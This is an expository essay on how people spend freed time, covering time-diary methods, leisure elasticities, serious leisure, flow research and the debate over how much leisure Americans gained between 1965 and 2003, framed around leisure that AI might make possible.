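# How people use freed time, and what that predicts about leisure enabled by AI

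## The question and how free time is measured

Freed time is the time people gain when something reduces their paid work, commute or chores. The cause could be a law that shortens the working week, a layoff, a dishwasher or a program that drafts reports. Freed time is distinct from the free time a person already had, and people don't always spend it on leisure. They also use it to sleep, cook, look after children or take a second job. Researchers have collected records of how people spend their days since at least the 1920s. The subject matters more now because AI may greatly reduce work, and the companies that build it also sell ways to spend the freed time.

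The simplest way to forecast how people will use extra free time is to assume they will divide it as they divide the free time they already have. If half of existing leisure goes to television, half of any extra leisure will too. But people may well spend the marginal hour, the next one they gain, differently from the average hour. Someone who sees friends every Saturday may be unable to see them on a Tuesday as well, while someone with an unfinished video game can always keep playing. Testing the assumption requires records of how people spend whole days.

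### The time diary

A time diary records everything a person did in a day or week, in order, with start and end times. The United States has run a continuous diary survey since January 2003. For the latest edition, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), interviewers spoke by telephone to about 6,100 people aged 15 and over during 2025. Each person described what they did in the 24 hours ending at 4 a.m. on the day of the call and how long each activity took. They also said where they were and who was with them, except during sleep and grooming. Coders then gave each activity a six-digit code within one of 17 broad categories.

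The method's strength is that every diary adds up to 24 hours, so a person who reports more of one activity must report less of another. But one day is a poor guide to a person's habits. A woman who plays tennis every Tuesday looks like a non-player if the interviewer asks about Wednesday. The published averages therefore cover everybody, including people who did none of the activity that day. On an average day in 2025, only 30 percent of people socialized, and those who did spent 1.9 hours at it.

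People also keep fairly accurate diaries, at least in the aggregate. For *A validation study of the Eurostat harmonised European time use study (HETUS)*, Harms, Gershuny and colleagues (2019) had volunteers in Oxfordshire fill in the standard European diary while wearing a camera that took a picture every 20 to 30 seconds. Among the 131 people with usable records from both, average times from diary and camera differed by less than 10 percent for eight of ten kinds of activity. Individual diaries matched less well, with significant differences in four of the ten activities. The volunteers were unusually well educated (72 percent had been to university) and may have been more careful than most people.

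### American leisure in 2025

Americans averaged 5.2 hours of leisure and sports a day in 2025 and spent half of that, 2.6 hours, watching television. They spent 35 minutes socializing, down from 41 in 2015, and 37 minutes playing games or using a computer for leisure, up from 25. They spent 16 minutes reading for personal interest, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Americans age 15 and over read for an average of 16 minutes* (2026).

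These figures vary a good deal with age and employment. People aged 35 to 44 had 3.9 hours of leisure a day, and people over 75 had 7.4. Those aged 15 to 19 spent an hour and a half on games and computers. Employed people had 4.2 hours of leisure, and people without a job, many of them retired, had 6.7. Socializing here means meeting face to face, since coders put calls and texts in a separate category. The fall in socializing since 2015 could reflect less contact or contact by other means.

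The 2025 figures include no diaries for September 30 through November 11, because interviewing stopped during the federal government shutdown. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Federal Government Shutdown* notice, statisticians weighted the diaries from November 12 through December 30 to represent the whole quarter, so about seven weeks, including Thanksgiving and Christmas, stand for thirteen. Response rates among the people affected were also low. The bureau has historically found little seasonal variation in its diaries, but it cannot quantify the shutdown's effect, so small changes between 2024 and 2025 deserve little weight.

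### What diaries miss

When a person does two things at once, the American survey counts only the main activity, and if the person cannot choose, the interviewer records the one mentioned first. For example, if someone scrolls through a phone while mainly watching a film, only the film is counted. The only exception is looking after children under 13, which the survey records even when it is not the main activity.

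In *Time-use surveys*, Drago and Stewart (2010) measured how much this leaves out. They compared the 2006 American survey, in which some people volunteered a second activity, with a 1998–99 survey whose interviewers asked, "What else were you doing?" People reported 0.45 secondary activities a day, totaling 37 minutes, in the first survey and 8.74, totaling 541 minutes, in the second.

The nine-hour figure is too high because the 1998–99 survey did not record a separate length for the second activity, so a five-minute chat during an hour of housework counted as an hour of conversation. Conversation alone came to almost five hours a day. Drago and Stewart checked the size of the error using questions on eating that did ask for separate lengths. People reported eating for 16 minutes a day while doing something else, but using the main activity's length would have given 112 minutes. The true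 amount of time spent doing two things at once lies between the two surveys' figures, probably far from both.

Phone use falls into this gap. In a researchers' forum thread, *How time spent on smartphone is coded?*, a user of the American data reported finding no code for it. Coders classify phone use by purpose, so a text message counts as communication, an online purchase as shopping, and a social media session as leisure computing. In 2025 people reported only 13 minutes a day of leisure computer use, excluding games, as a main activity, and those aged 15 to 24 reported 25. The phones of 319 students in *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use* (2022) logged 102 minutes a day on four social media apps. Students are not the whole age group, but that alone probably doesn't explain a fourfold difference. The European diary handles phone use better because it has fields for secondary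 activities and for the use of technology, though a glance at a message is still easily missed in its ten-minute slots.

Research on screens also commonly uses recall questions and device logs. Recall questions ask people to estimate their usual use ("how many hours a day do you spend on your phone?"). Device logs come from the phone's operating system, which continuously records calls, texts and app use (Wenz et al., 2024). The meta-analysis *Discrepancies Between Logged and Self-Reported Digital Media Use* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled 44 studies that had both measures and found a correlation of only 0.38 between estimated and logged use. In a further 49 comparisons of averages, the estimate was within 5 percent of the log in three, too high in 23 and too low in 23, so no simple correction exists. The students above estimated 146 minutes, but their logs showed 102.

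Logs measure minutes on a device better than time diaries do, but they miss everything else, including sleep, cooking and football. They also can't show whether someone spent an evening alone with a phone or with friends and a phone on the table. Only diaries cover the whole day, so they are needed to find out where freed hours went. Logs are a useful check on device use, which diaries measure worst.

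### The average hour and the marginal hour

Time diaries can be used to estimate how people spend an extra hour of free time. In *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (2020), Aguiar, Bils and colleagues grouped American diaries from 2004 to 2017 by sex, age, education, industry, region and period, then compared the mix of activities in groups with more and less leisure. Much of the variation in leisure came from the labor market, above all the recession that began in 2007. They assumed that a group that lost work did not also happen to have an unusual taste for a particular activity, such as video games.

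Their result is an elasticity for each activity: the percentage by which time in it grows when total leisure grows by 1 percent. An activity with an elasticity above one is a leisure luxury, whose share grows as leisure grows. For men aged 21 to 30, recreational computing, including games, had an elasticity of 2.48, television 1.19 and socializing 0.46. Multiplying an activity's elasticity by its share of average leisure gives its share of the marginal hour. Computing made up 7.8 percent of these men's leisure, so it would absorb about 19 percent of an added hour. The same arithmetic for every category gives this division:

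| Men aged 21–30 | Minutes of an average leisure hour | Minutes of the next leisure hour |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep, meals and grooming beyond 7 hours a day | 24 | 18 |
| Television and film, including streaming | 16 | 19 |
| Other leisure (reading, exercise, hobbies) | 8 | 8 |
| Socializing | 7 | 3 |
| Recreational computing and games | 5 | 12 |

The computing figure is the least certain. When Aguiar and colleagues also controlled for industry, which mostly separates out men who had been out of work for a year, the elasticity fell to 1.53, and the 12 minutes would become 7. Computing was also a luxury for older men and for women, but a weaker one, with elasticities between about 1.4 and 1.8.

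Comparing weekends with weekdays is a cruder test, and it gives a different result. On weekend days and holidays in 2025, full-time workers had 2.8 more hours of leisure than on weekdays. They spent 44 percent of the extra time on television, 22 percent on socializing and 11 percent on games and computers. Socializing was only 11 percent of their weekday leisure, so its share grew as they had more leisure, as a luxury's would. The most likely explanation is that a weekend frees people's friends at the same time and a layoff does not. If so, how people use an extra hour depends on when they get it and who else is free.

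### Four predictions

The British economist John Maynard Keynes made the best-known hopeful forecast in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He expected living standards in advanced countries to be four to eight times as high within a century. He distinguished relative needs, which people feel only because they want to outdo others and which may have no limit, from absolute needs, which can be met. Once absolute needs were met, he predicted, people would prefer to put their energies elsewhere, and a fifteen-hour week would satisfy what remained of the urge to work. The lasting problem of mankind would then be how "to live wisely and agreeably and well."

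Keynes both hoped for this future and dreaded it. He thought the rich of his day, whom he called an advance guard, had mostly failed at leisure, and he feared a general "nervous breakdown" among people bred to strive. He quoted the epitaph of a charwoman whose idea of heaven was to do nothing forever while listening to others sing, and remarked that life would be tolerable only for those who did the singing. But he expected that with more experience people would use their freedom quite differently from the rich, and he recommended "mild preparations" by practicing the arts of life. If he was right, how people use free time in the first months after gaining it is a poor guide to how they will use it ten years later.

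According to a Project Syndicate commentary, developed countries are about as wealthy as Keynes expected, but most workers still work around 40 hours a week instead of the short week he predicted.

Others expect screens to fill freed time. In *Kinky labor supply and the attention tax*, Kortina and Patel attribute part of the fall in young American men's employment to media entertainment becoming cheaper, better and easier to get. The best argument for this view is that screen products improve every year, unlike a walk in the park. Between 2004–07 and 2014–17, young men's recreational computing rose by 2.7 hours a week while their total leisure rose by only 2.3, so their other leisure shrank. Of the 60 percent increase in computing, Aguiar and colleagues attribute 22 percentage points to having more leisure and 38 to better products. They also estimate that the better products lowered young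 men's working hours by about 2 percent, which would mean that better entertainment can lead people to work less as well as fill the free time they already have.

However, men aged 31 to 55 spent no more time on recreational computing at the end of the period than at the start. The word "better" is also a problem, because the model treats a rise in minutes, after allowing for extra leisure, as a rise in quality. Aguiar and colleagues say that their data cannot show whether an activity is habit-forming. Engagement optimization, the practice of designing or ranking a product to maximize clicks, minutes or return visits, could produce the same rise in recorded minutes without making people's leisure more enjoyable.

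A third school thinks work and chores will fill the freed hours. The Swedish economist Staffan Linder argued in *The Harried Leisure Class* (1970) that as hourly pay rises, each idle hour costs more in lost earnings. People respond by using more goods in their leisure, which they must then spend time choosing, buying and maintaining. In *The Overworked American*, the American economist and sociologist Juliet Schor put more weight on employers. She argued that firms prefer to have fewer people work longer hours and pass on productivity gains as higher pay instead of time off, and that workers get used to spending the money.

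The strongest evidence for refilling comes from *Post-industrious society* (Gershuny and Fisher, 2014), which uses diaries from 16 countries over five decades. Paid and unpaid work together stayed roughly constant and came to similar totals across countries. Gershuny and Fisher also give an explanation that Linder and Schor emphasize less. The rich once lived on land and shares, which earned money whether or not they worked, but today's high earners live on their own skills and must be present to use them, so long hours have become a mark of status. A steady national average can hide large gains for some people and losses for others, so it doesn't show what happens to a particular person whose Friday becomes free. The mix of work also changed, as men's and women's patterns converged.

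The last prediction is that the outcome depends on which products and institutions are available. Fewer writers explicitly defend it than the others, but much of the theory tends to support it. Gershuny and Fisher point out that economics alone cannot determine whether paid work, unpaid work or leisure should grow as countries get richer. Schor's criticism of employers implies that different rules would lead to different working hours. Aguiar and colleagues assume that people divide their time according to the relative quality of what is available, which makes the supply of pastimes decisive. The weekend is the clearest example, since a shared day off is an institution, and Americans spend twice as long socializing on weekend days as on weekdays. The weakness of this view is that it can fit almost any result after the fact. It is useful only if similar people, given similar amounts of free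 time under different arrangements, spend it differently.

### What to ask of each case

How much a case of freed time can contribute to this dispute depends on its details:

- Who gained the time? Young men put far more of an extra hour into computing than other adults do, and parents of small children start from much less leisure than retired people.
- In what form did it come? Twenty minutes a day, a free Friday and an empty year are different things, and it matters whether friends and family are free at the same time.
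- What happened to pay? A worker who keeps full wages can afford a sailing course, and one who loses them may have little besides the television, or may look for more work.
- How did anyone record it? A diary shows what the hours displaced but hides the phone beside the plate. A recall question yields what people believe they do, and a log covers one device.

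## Serious leisure: what absorbing pursuits are and who has them

Keynes's hope that people would learn to live well with little work assumes that some pastimes can hold a person's interest for decades. The Canadian sociologist Robert Stebbins (1938–2026) studied such pastimes from the 1970s onward and named them serious leisure. *Citizen Science as Serious Leisure* (Stebbins, 2023) defines it as "the systematic pursuit of an amateur, hobbyist, or volunteer activity" that is substantial and fulfilling enough for the participant to find a career in it. A career here means an unpaid progression in skill, knowledge and experience.

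Amateurs work in art, science, sport and entertainment, where professionals do the same thing for a living. Hobbyists have no professional counterparts. They include collectors, model makers, canoeists, mushroom gatherers and people who read deeply in one subject. Volunteers choose to help people outside their own family for little or no pay. Stebbins gives six qualities that all of them share:

- They sometimes have to persevere, as someone learning to be a museum guide does.
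- They have a career in the activity, with turning points and stages of achievement.
- They make an effort that draws on special knowledge, training, experience or skill.
- They gain lasting benefits, such as a sense of accomplishment, a better opinion of themselves, company, or an object like a painting or a chair.
- They join a social world of clubs, events and customs, which usually has no central authority.
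- They identify with the pursuit, and will tell people "I am an amateur botanist."

Casual leisure is immediately pleasant and short-lived, and it needs little or no training. Stebbins counts play, relaxation, entertainment, conversation and undemanding aerobic exercise as casual, so the category is wider than passive leisure and includes activities such as dinner with friends. Project-based leisure is a one-off or occasional undertaking that takes planning and effort but that people don't intend to continue, such as building a garden wall, putting on a puppet show or traveling to the Galápagos to see the marine life.

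Stebbins at first expected serious leisure to matter most in a society with less work. In 1982 he called it "a main route" for people who would look to leisure to express their abilities, according to Veal's *A critique of serious leisure as theory* (2021). He still wrote of a "job-reduced future" in 2001, but left the idea out of his 2020 synthesis. Whether serious leisure could fill this role depends partly on what people need to start it.

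### From the first evening to the tenth year

Amateur astronomy, one of the pursuits Stebbins studied, can begin at almost no cost, when someone borrows a pair of binoculars and enjoys an evening looking at the Moon from the garden. Stebbins would call this dabbling, a form of casual leisure, and most people who try it stop there.

Over the next year, beginners who want to see more have to learn their way around the sky, choose a telescope and stand outside in winter, where clouds often block the view. The rewards are small at this stage, because a galaxy looks like a gray smudge to someone who has not yet learned to observe it. Stebbins describes beginners as reading about the subject and then looking for others who share the interest, in a club or an adult education class. A club helps a lot, since its members answer questions and may lend equipment.

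After a few years the observer may be sending measurements to an organization that collects them for scientific use, and by the tenth year publishing observations, holding office in the club and running public star nights. The deeper rewards in Stebbins's list, such as self-fulfillment, belonging and an identity, mostly come in this later period. Some people eventually reach what Stebbins calls saturation, when they feel they have got all they can from the activity, and move on to another. Others give up earlier because of family, work or illness.

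A beginner can sing in a choir with forty other people on the first evening, so some of the reward comes at once, but choir members have to be free at the same hour every week. An extra twenty minutes a day would help neither the singer nor the astronomer much. A free Friday would help the astronomer, who could stay up on Thursday night, but might do nothing for a singer whose choir meets on Tuesdays.

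Because the rewards come late, a researcher who follows people for six months after their working hours fall will see them during the demanding early stage of a new pursuit, and will probably undercount the pursuits that eventually last.

### Flow and the pager studies

Much of the case for absorbing pursuits comes from research on flow, a state of deep absorption in an activity. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi identified it in the early 1970s by interviewing surgeons, rock climbers, composers, dancers, chess players and athletes about the most challenging parts of what they did. Their accounts shared six themes, according to Moneta's *Applications of Flow to Work* (2017): concentration, a merging of action and awareness, loss of self-consciousness, a sense of control, clear feedback, and a feeling that the activity was worth doing for its own sake.

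Flow is most likely when a task has clear goals and stretches a person's skills without exceeding them. Csikszentmihalyi noticed in his own chess games that he had no fun against players who were much better or much worse, but could play for hours against someone at his own level.

Csikszentmihalyi and his colleagues used the experience-sampling method to find out where flow occurs in ordinary life. Participants carry a pager or phone that goes off at random times, and each time they write down what they are doing and how they feel. Unlike a time diary, the method records how people feel during an activity, without relying much on memory.

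Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre (1989), in *Optimal experience in work and leisure*, used pagers to follow 78 adult workers for a week. In *Flow*, Csikszentmihalyi gives fuller figures for what is apparently a larger sample, with over a hundred full-time workers and more than 4,800 responses. The pagers sounded eight times a day. At each signal, people rated the challenges they faced and the skills they were using on ten-point scales. The researchers counted them as in flow when both ratings were above their own averages for the week.

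By this definition, people were in flow in 54 percent of responses at work and 18 percent during leisure. Both ratings were below average, a condition Csikszentmihalyi called apathy, in 52 percent of leisure responses and 16 percent of work responses. Yet people more often said they would rather be doing something else when they were at work. Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre called this the paradox of work. Their explanations included that people judge work by social convention instead of by how they feel, and that they struggle to organize unstructured time. If the second explanation is right, many people would do poorly with freed time, at least at first.

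However, the definition favors work. Most jobs demand more than an evening at home does, so working moments will tend to be above a person's weekly average and a good restaurant meal will tend to count as apathy. The figure for leisure also combines reading, television, restaurants and visits from friends. And the 54 percent covers only the time people were actually working, about three-quarters of their time on the job. They spent the other quarter daydreaming, gossiping or doing personal business.

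### Television and the mood that lingers

Kubey, a communication researcher, and Csikszentmihalyi used the same method to study television, and summarized the work in Scientific American's *Television Addiction Is No Mere Metaphor*. Participants carried a beeper for a week and reported six to eight times a day. They felt relaxed and passive while watching television. The relaxation ended when they switched off the set, but the researchers reported that the passivity and lowered alertness continued. Participants said they had more trouble concentrating after viewing than before, which they rarely said of reading. They also said their mood improved after sports and hobbies.

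In Education Week's *Tune In, Zone Out* (1990), Kubey added that people got less satisfaction the longer they watched and that a "kind of inertia" made it harder to get up and do something active. If so, television affects leisure beyond the time spent watching, because it makes people less likely to start another activity afterward.

But low mood may also lead people to watch more television. In another experience-sampling study, Kubey and Csikszentmihalyi found that people's moods were lower before a heavy night of viewing than before a light one.

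People also watch television in different ways. *Flow* describes music lovers who dim the lights and settle into a favorite chair before putting on a record, and treats this as active listening. *Everything Will Flow* (2005) points out that television fans prepare for a favorite program in the same way, and criticizes Csikszentmihalyi for refusing to treat viewing as anything but passive. The objection is fair for devoted fans but applies less well to the average viewer, who reported low concentration while watching.

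### Later tests

Engeser and Baumann tried to fix the 1989 study's main weakness by asking about flow directly. For *Fluctuation of Flow and Affect in Everyday Life* (2014), they signaled 100 employees in Germany seven times a day for a week and collected 4,504 responses. Their questionnaire had ten items on flow and others on happiness and on stress, nervousness and worry. The table gives averages on scales from 1 to 7.

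| Activity at the signal | Share of signals | Flow | Happiness | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 35% | 5.28 | 4.92 | 3.01 |
| Gardening, music, painting | 2% | 5.72 | 5.68 | 2.25 |
| Sport and exercise | 2% | 5.52 | 5.67 | 2.66 |
| Reading, learning, browsing | 5% | 5.29 | 5.20 | 2.44 |
| Going for a walk | 2% | 5.09 | 5.62 | 2.19 |
| Time with friends and loved ones | 8% | 4.95 | 5.46 | 2.49 |
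| Television, film, music listening | 6% | 4.35 | 5.21 | 2.38 |
| Resting | 3% | 4.25 | 5.31 | 2.26 |
| Housework | 11% | 4.93 | 4.89 | 3.04 |

Engeser and Baumann confirmed the earlier finding that work produces more flow than leisure, but the gap was small for active leisure, which averaged 5.20, and it disappeared when they controlled for how much people felt was at stake. Creative hobbies and sport produced more flow than work. Passive leisure produced much less, at 4.33, but people were happier and less stressed during it than at work, which explains much of why they prefer it. Engeser and Baumann also expected flow at work to make people happier in the leisure that followed, but they found no such effect.

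Creative hobbies made up only 87 of the responses, so their high scores came from a few people on a few occasions. The signals also stopped at 9 p.m., so the responses missed much of the evening's television.

Later research gives less support to another claim by Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre, that people have many more positive feelings at work than in leisure. Biskup, Kaplan and colleagues (2019), in *Just how miserable is work*, pooled 59 studies and found no difference in positive feelings between work and the rest of the day. Negative feelings were slightly stronger at work, by about as much as they differ between watching television and playing board games. The paper also cites a far larger phone study, with about 1.5 million responses from 20,000 people, in which work ranked second lowest for happiness among 39 activities, above only being sick in bed.

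Moneta showed British workers descriptions of flow and asked whether they had ever experienced it. Among those who had, more than 58 percent gave a leisure activity as their best example. This can be true even if flow is more frequent at work, because people spend far more hours at work than on their favorite hobby.

Some researchers have explained the appeal of social media by flow, usually after asking people directly whether they felt absorbed while using it. Knierim, Schulz and colleagues (2026), in *Flow on Social Media*, instead asked 40 students in Germany to list every activity that had put them in flow, three times a day for five days, while software logged their app use. All the students used social media for more than half an hour a day. Of 673 reports, 14 (2 percent) involved social media, compared with 307 for study and work, 54 for sport and other physical activity, 26 for gaming,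 19 for television or films and 11 for art. Flow was generally rarer on days of heavier social media use and among heavier users, though this does not prove that scrolling prevented it. The counts also aren't adjusted for the time spent on each activity, so 11 reports of flow from art could be a very high rate if few students drew or played music that week.

### How many people have such a pursuit

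Participation surveys cover the arts, sport, crafts and volunteering, but they are a poor guide to serious leisure. A survey of who made pottery in the past year counts someone who made one bowl on vacation the same as someone who has owned a kiln for a decade. Adding up the surveys would also triple-count anyone who sings, runs and volunteers.

Moneta's figures suggest a rough upper limit on the share of people who have serious leisure. In one sample of British workers, 32.7 percent said they had never had a flow experience, even when Moneta described it in moderate terms. If 58 percent of the rest have their best example of flow in leisure, about 39 percent of workers have some leisure activity that fully absorbs them. But some of them may do it only rarely, such as skiing for one week a year, which is hardly a career in Stebbins's sense. The sample also leaves out retired people, who have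 the most free time.

Time diaries help check how many adults have a serious pursuit. In the 2025 American survey, television, socializing, games, computers and reading took up all but about 70 minutes of the average day's leisure. The remaining time, about eight hours a week, covered sport, crafts, music, resting and much else. If one adult in four spent eight hours a week on a serious pursuit, that would account for an average of two of those eight hours across all adults, which seems plausible. The share of adults with such a pursuit could hardly be much above 40 percent unless most people's pursuits took only an hour or two a week or consisted of reading or games.

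One in four is therefore a reasonable guess, but the evidence would fit anything from one in ten to two in five. The definition adds to the uncertainty because serious gamers and readers are counted in other categories, and the American survey classes volunteering separately from leisure. According to Veal, Stebbins estimated that casual leisure makes up about 80 percent of all leisure activity, which roughly fits the diaries.

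People with an absorbing pursuit differ from the rest of the population. Wealthier people are more likely to take part in physically active and cultural leisure. Moneta suggests that some people deliberately choose undemanding jobs and save their energy for climbing, sailing or diving on weekends. They would put the time freed by shorter hours straight into something they already do. People without such a pursuit would first have to take one up.

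### Happier pursuits or happier people

People with absorbing hobbies might be happier because of the hobbies, or they might have been richer, healthier and more outgoing to begin with. Comparing hobbyists with television viewers cannot separate these explanations. In *Leisure Choices and Employee Well-Being*, Kuykendall, Lei and colleagues (2020) avoided part of this problem by comparing how the same people felt during different activities. They recruited 264 full-time US workers who had watched television and done at least one other leisure activity the day before. Participants reconstructed the day and rated how they had felt during each activity on a scale from 1 to 11.

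Television was as relaxing as other leisure and as good for forgetting about work. Physical activity was the exception. It was much less relaxing than television (by 2.1 points) and made people no happier in the moment. People rated creative activities, such as making things, higher than television by 1.8 points for meaning, 1.7 for feeling capable and 0.75 for happiness. Across all kinds of leisure, the gain in satisfaction over television was small to moderate (0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations).

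In a second study, 538 workers felt more energetic and alert during every other kind of leisure than when watching television. But they were slightly less anxious watching television than when exercising, socializing or doing something mentally stimulating.

This design controls for differences between people but not between occasions. Someone may go to a painting class when he has energy and watch television when he has none, and Kuykendall and colleagues suggest that some viewers would rather do something else but are too tired. Most people who hated painting have also stopped, so the painters in any sample are mostly those it suits. Someone who took it up only because he had Fridays free would probably get less out of it than they do.

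Temperament plays a part too. Moneta cites a study of Swedish twins in which genes accounted for about a third of the variation in how often people experience flow. The same genes mattered at work, in leisure and in household maintenance, so some hobbyists are probably people who become absorbed in most things. A heritability of a third still leaves plenty of room for circumstances, and it does not support Moneta's conclusion that a small share of people cannot enter flow at all.

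People who already have an absorbing pursuit seem to feel somewhat better during it than while watching television. These studies can't show whether joining a choir would make a newly free person happier over the years, because none of them randomly assigned people to a pursuit and followed them.

### Rest, taste and class

Critics have also described serious leisure as a ranking of pastimes by middle-class taste. Veal notes that a 1996 study by Parker used survey data to suggest that serious leisure was largely middle-class, and that Stebbins dismissed this as an opinion in need of "nuancing." Stebbins pointed to research on motor sports that attract working-class participants. More broadly, Veal objects that almost all the research covers only serious leisure, so nobody has properly tested whether casual leisure lacks its supposed benefits. Most activities can also be done either casually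 or seriously, and Veal and others would replace the two categories with a scale along which a person could move in either direction over a lifetime.

The flow figures offer little support for the idea that educated professionals are better at leisure. Shortform's *The Paradox Jobs Pose to Flow*, a summary of Csikszentmihalyi's book, reports apathy in 61 percent of managers' leisure responses and 46 percent of blue-collar workers'. Part of the gap may again come from defining apathy relative to each person's weekly average, since a demanding job raises a manager's average and makes an ordinary evening more likely to fall below it.

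There is fairly strong evidence that casual leisure has benefits of its own. Resting had one of the lowest stress scores in Engeser and Baumann's study, and people were happier resting than working. Kuykendall and colleagues found that television was as good as any hobby for recovering from a day's work. Conversation, which is casual leisure by Stebbins's definition, scored 2.2 points higher than television for feeling connected to others and 0.7 points higher for happiness. The low scores were mainly for solitary or inattentive watching and scrolling, which are only part of casual leisure.

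People may also need both kinds. Engeser and Baumann note that flow shares some features with stress, including in measurements of the hormone cortisol, and argue that people should alternate challenge with rest. Too much rest becomes boring, and too much challenge wears people out. On that view, an evening on the sofa does more for a nurse after a twelve-hour shift than for someone who has not worked for a year.

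Stebbins has partly moved in this direction. His earlier books held that a good leisure lifestyle had to include a serious pursuit, though Veal says there was no evidence for this. In his 2020 synthesis, Stebbins no longer requires serious leisure and says people reach their best leisure lifestyle by combining two or three of the forms of leisure.

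## Sixty years of leisure in the United States

By one count, American men cut their paid work by about 12 hours a week between 1965 and 2003, and American women cut their housework by about 10. Few cases of freed time cover so many people or so many years, and people had decades to take up new activities. Most of the leisure they gained seems to have gone to television. The size of the gain is harder to establish, because it depends on whether eating lunch at work, mowing the lawn and dressing a child count as leisure.

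### How much leisure Americans gained

The best-known estimate comes from *Measuring Trends in Leisure* (Aguiar and Hurst, 2007), which found that men's leisure grew by roughly 6 to 9 hours a week between 1965 and 2003, and women's by roughly 4 to 8. Working-age Americans did about as much paid work on average in 2003 as in 1965, so paid hours alone don't show the change.

Aguiar and Hurst combined five diary surveys, from 1965–66, 1975–76, 1985, 1992–94 and 2003. Different teams had run them for different purposes; the Environmental Protection Agency, for example, paid for the one in the early 1990s. The 1965 survey covered only 2,001 people, 776 of them from Jackson, Michigan, while the 2003 survey covered 20,720. The early surveys sorted activities into fewer than 100 categories and the 2003 survey into more than 300, so Aguiar and Hurst had to match the categories one by one. They kept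 only the 27,566 people aged 21 to 65 who had not retired, and adjusted for Americans becoming older, better educated and less likely to have children.

They reasoned that leisure is time for which money is a poor substitute. Someone who buys a takeout meal saves the time of cooking it, but nobody can pay another person to watch a film for them. This still leaves many activities in doubt, so Aguiar and Hurst used four definitions:

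- The narrowest covers entertainment, socializing, relaxing and sport, along with gardening, pets and playing with children.
- A wider one adds sleep, meals and grooming.
- A third adds the rest of child care, such as feeding, bathing and help with homework.
- The widest covers everything except paid work and housework, so it also takes in education, doctor's visits, volunteering and caring for other adults.

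In a January 2006 version of the study, Aguiar and Hurst preferred the third definition, by which men had gained 7.9 hours of leisure a week and women 6.0. Even by the narrowest definition, the average adult had gained 5.1 hours. Depending on the definition, the gain is equivalent to five to ten extra weeks of vacation a year.

Men gained leisure mainly because they did less paid work, and partly because fewer of them had jobs. In the surveys, the share of men with a job fell from 97 percent in 1965 to 87 percent in 2003. Men without jobs had 29 more hours of leisure a week than employed men, so the fall in employment added about 3 hours a week to the average man's leisure. Employed men gained nearly 4 hours a week.

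Women gained leisure because their hours of housework fell by more than their hours of paid work rose. The average woman gained 6.0 hours a week, less than the gain for women with jobs (9.6) or women without them (10.2). The average rose less because the share of women with jobs grew from 48 to 74 percent, and women with jobs had 21 fewer hours of leisure than the others. A woman who took a job during the period may therefore have lost leisure, while one who stayed at home throughout gained a great deal.

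Most of the gain also came early. In his blog post *Overworked?*, the economist John Quiggin (John Q, 2007) pointed out that more than half of it came between 1965 and 1975 on any of the four definitions, and that most of the definitions show little change after 1985. He thought the figures fitted Juliet Schor's account, in which leisure grew until the 1970s and then declined, at least as well as they fitted a story of dramatic long-term growth. *The Increase in Leisure Inequality* (Aguiar and Hurst, 2008) likewise found that almost the whole gain came before 1985. After that, men's leisure stayed about level and women's fell by 3 hours a week.

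### Where the added leisure went

People spent roughly two-thirds of the added leisure watching television, according to Kiplinger, and the share was similar across population groups. On the narrowest definition of leisure, which puts the gain at about 5 hours a week, that is more than 3 extra hours of television a week, or nearly half an hour a day. People also spent somewhat more time exercising and on the internet, less time reading, and about half an hour a week less at church.

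In the 1985 survey, people rated how much they enjoyed activities from 0 to 10. Television scored 7.8, reading 8.3, art and music 9.0 and playing sports 9.2. Paid work scored 7.0, so television ranked above work but well below the activities that Stebbins would call serious leisure when people keep them up. The ratings have the same weakness as the comparisons of hobbyists and television viewers, because the people who play sports are mostly those who like playing them. Still, the ratings make it hard to argue that people chose television simply because they enjoyed it most. Television was cheap, needed no partner and was available at any hour.

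### Lunch, lawns and child care

Ramey (2007), in *How Much has Leisure Really Increased Since 1965?*, reanalyzed Aguiar and Hurst's data and found that leisure had grown much less than they estimated, by 1 to 4 hours a week for men and 3 to 5 for women. Two of her three objections to their estimates concern consistency between surveys.

The more important difference is how the surveys classify lunch breaks at work. The surveys of 1965, 1975 and 1985 recorded meals and coffee breaks at work separately, and Aguiar and Hurst counted them as work. The 2003 survey put ordinary lunch breaks under eating and drinking, which three of their definitions treat as leisure. Meals and coffee breaks at work took 2.3 hours a week in 1965, averaged over all adults. When Ramey removed them from work in every year, the fall in average paid work since 1965 shrank from 4.5 hours a week to 2.2.

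The other inconsistency is in how the surveys classed yard work. The earlier surveys counted raking leaves and cleaning the pool as home maintenance, but the 2003 survey grouped these chores with gardening, which Aguiar and Hurst counted as leisure. Time in their gardening and pets category rose from 0.6 hours a week in 1993 to 1.7 in 2003, largely because of this change.

Ramey's remaining objection is to the definition of leisure. She proposed counting an activity as housework if people commonly pay others to do it, or if they enjoy it less than their jobs. Playing with children scored 8.8 in the 1985 ratings, so she left it in leisure. Routine care of children past infancy scored 6.4, below paid work, so she moved it to housework along with the care of other adults. The table compares the two sets of estimates, using Ramey's recalculation of the original figures.

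| Hours of leisure gained per week, 1965–2003 | Men, Aguiar and Hurst | Men, Ramey | Women, Aguiar and Hurst | Women, Ramey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, socializing, relaxing and sport | 5.8 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| The above plus sleep, meals and grooming | 6.4 | 1.4 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| The above plus child care | 8.3 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| Everything except paid work and housework | 8.6 | 3.1 | 8.0 | 4.9 |

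The widest definition of leisure is the most useful for tracing freed time, because it counts every hour as work, housework or leisure. Aguiar and Hurst estimate that men put about 70 percent of the time freed from paid work into leisure and the rest into housework. Ramey estimates that men put only a third into leisure and two-thirds into housework and looking after others. Women's freed time came from housework. Aguiar and Hurst estimate that women put 77 percent of it into leisure and 23 percent into paid work, while Ramey estimates 56 percent and 44 percent.

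Ramey is right about lunch, because meals at work should be coded consistently, and Aguiar and Hurst acknowledged in 2008 that the coding had changed between surveys. Whether child care counts as leisure is a judgment call. Aguiar and Hurst argued that parents can pay someone to keep a child clean and fed but cannot buy the bond that comes from spending time together, and in 2008 they counted child care and gardening as neither leisure nor housework. By that definition, with the lunch coding still uncorrected, men had gained 4.7 hours of leisure a week since 1965 and women 3.3. Both had also gained 1.8 hours a week with children.

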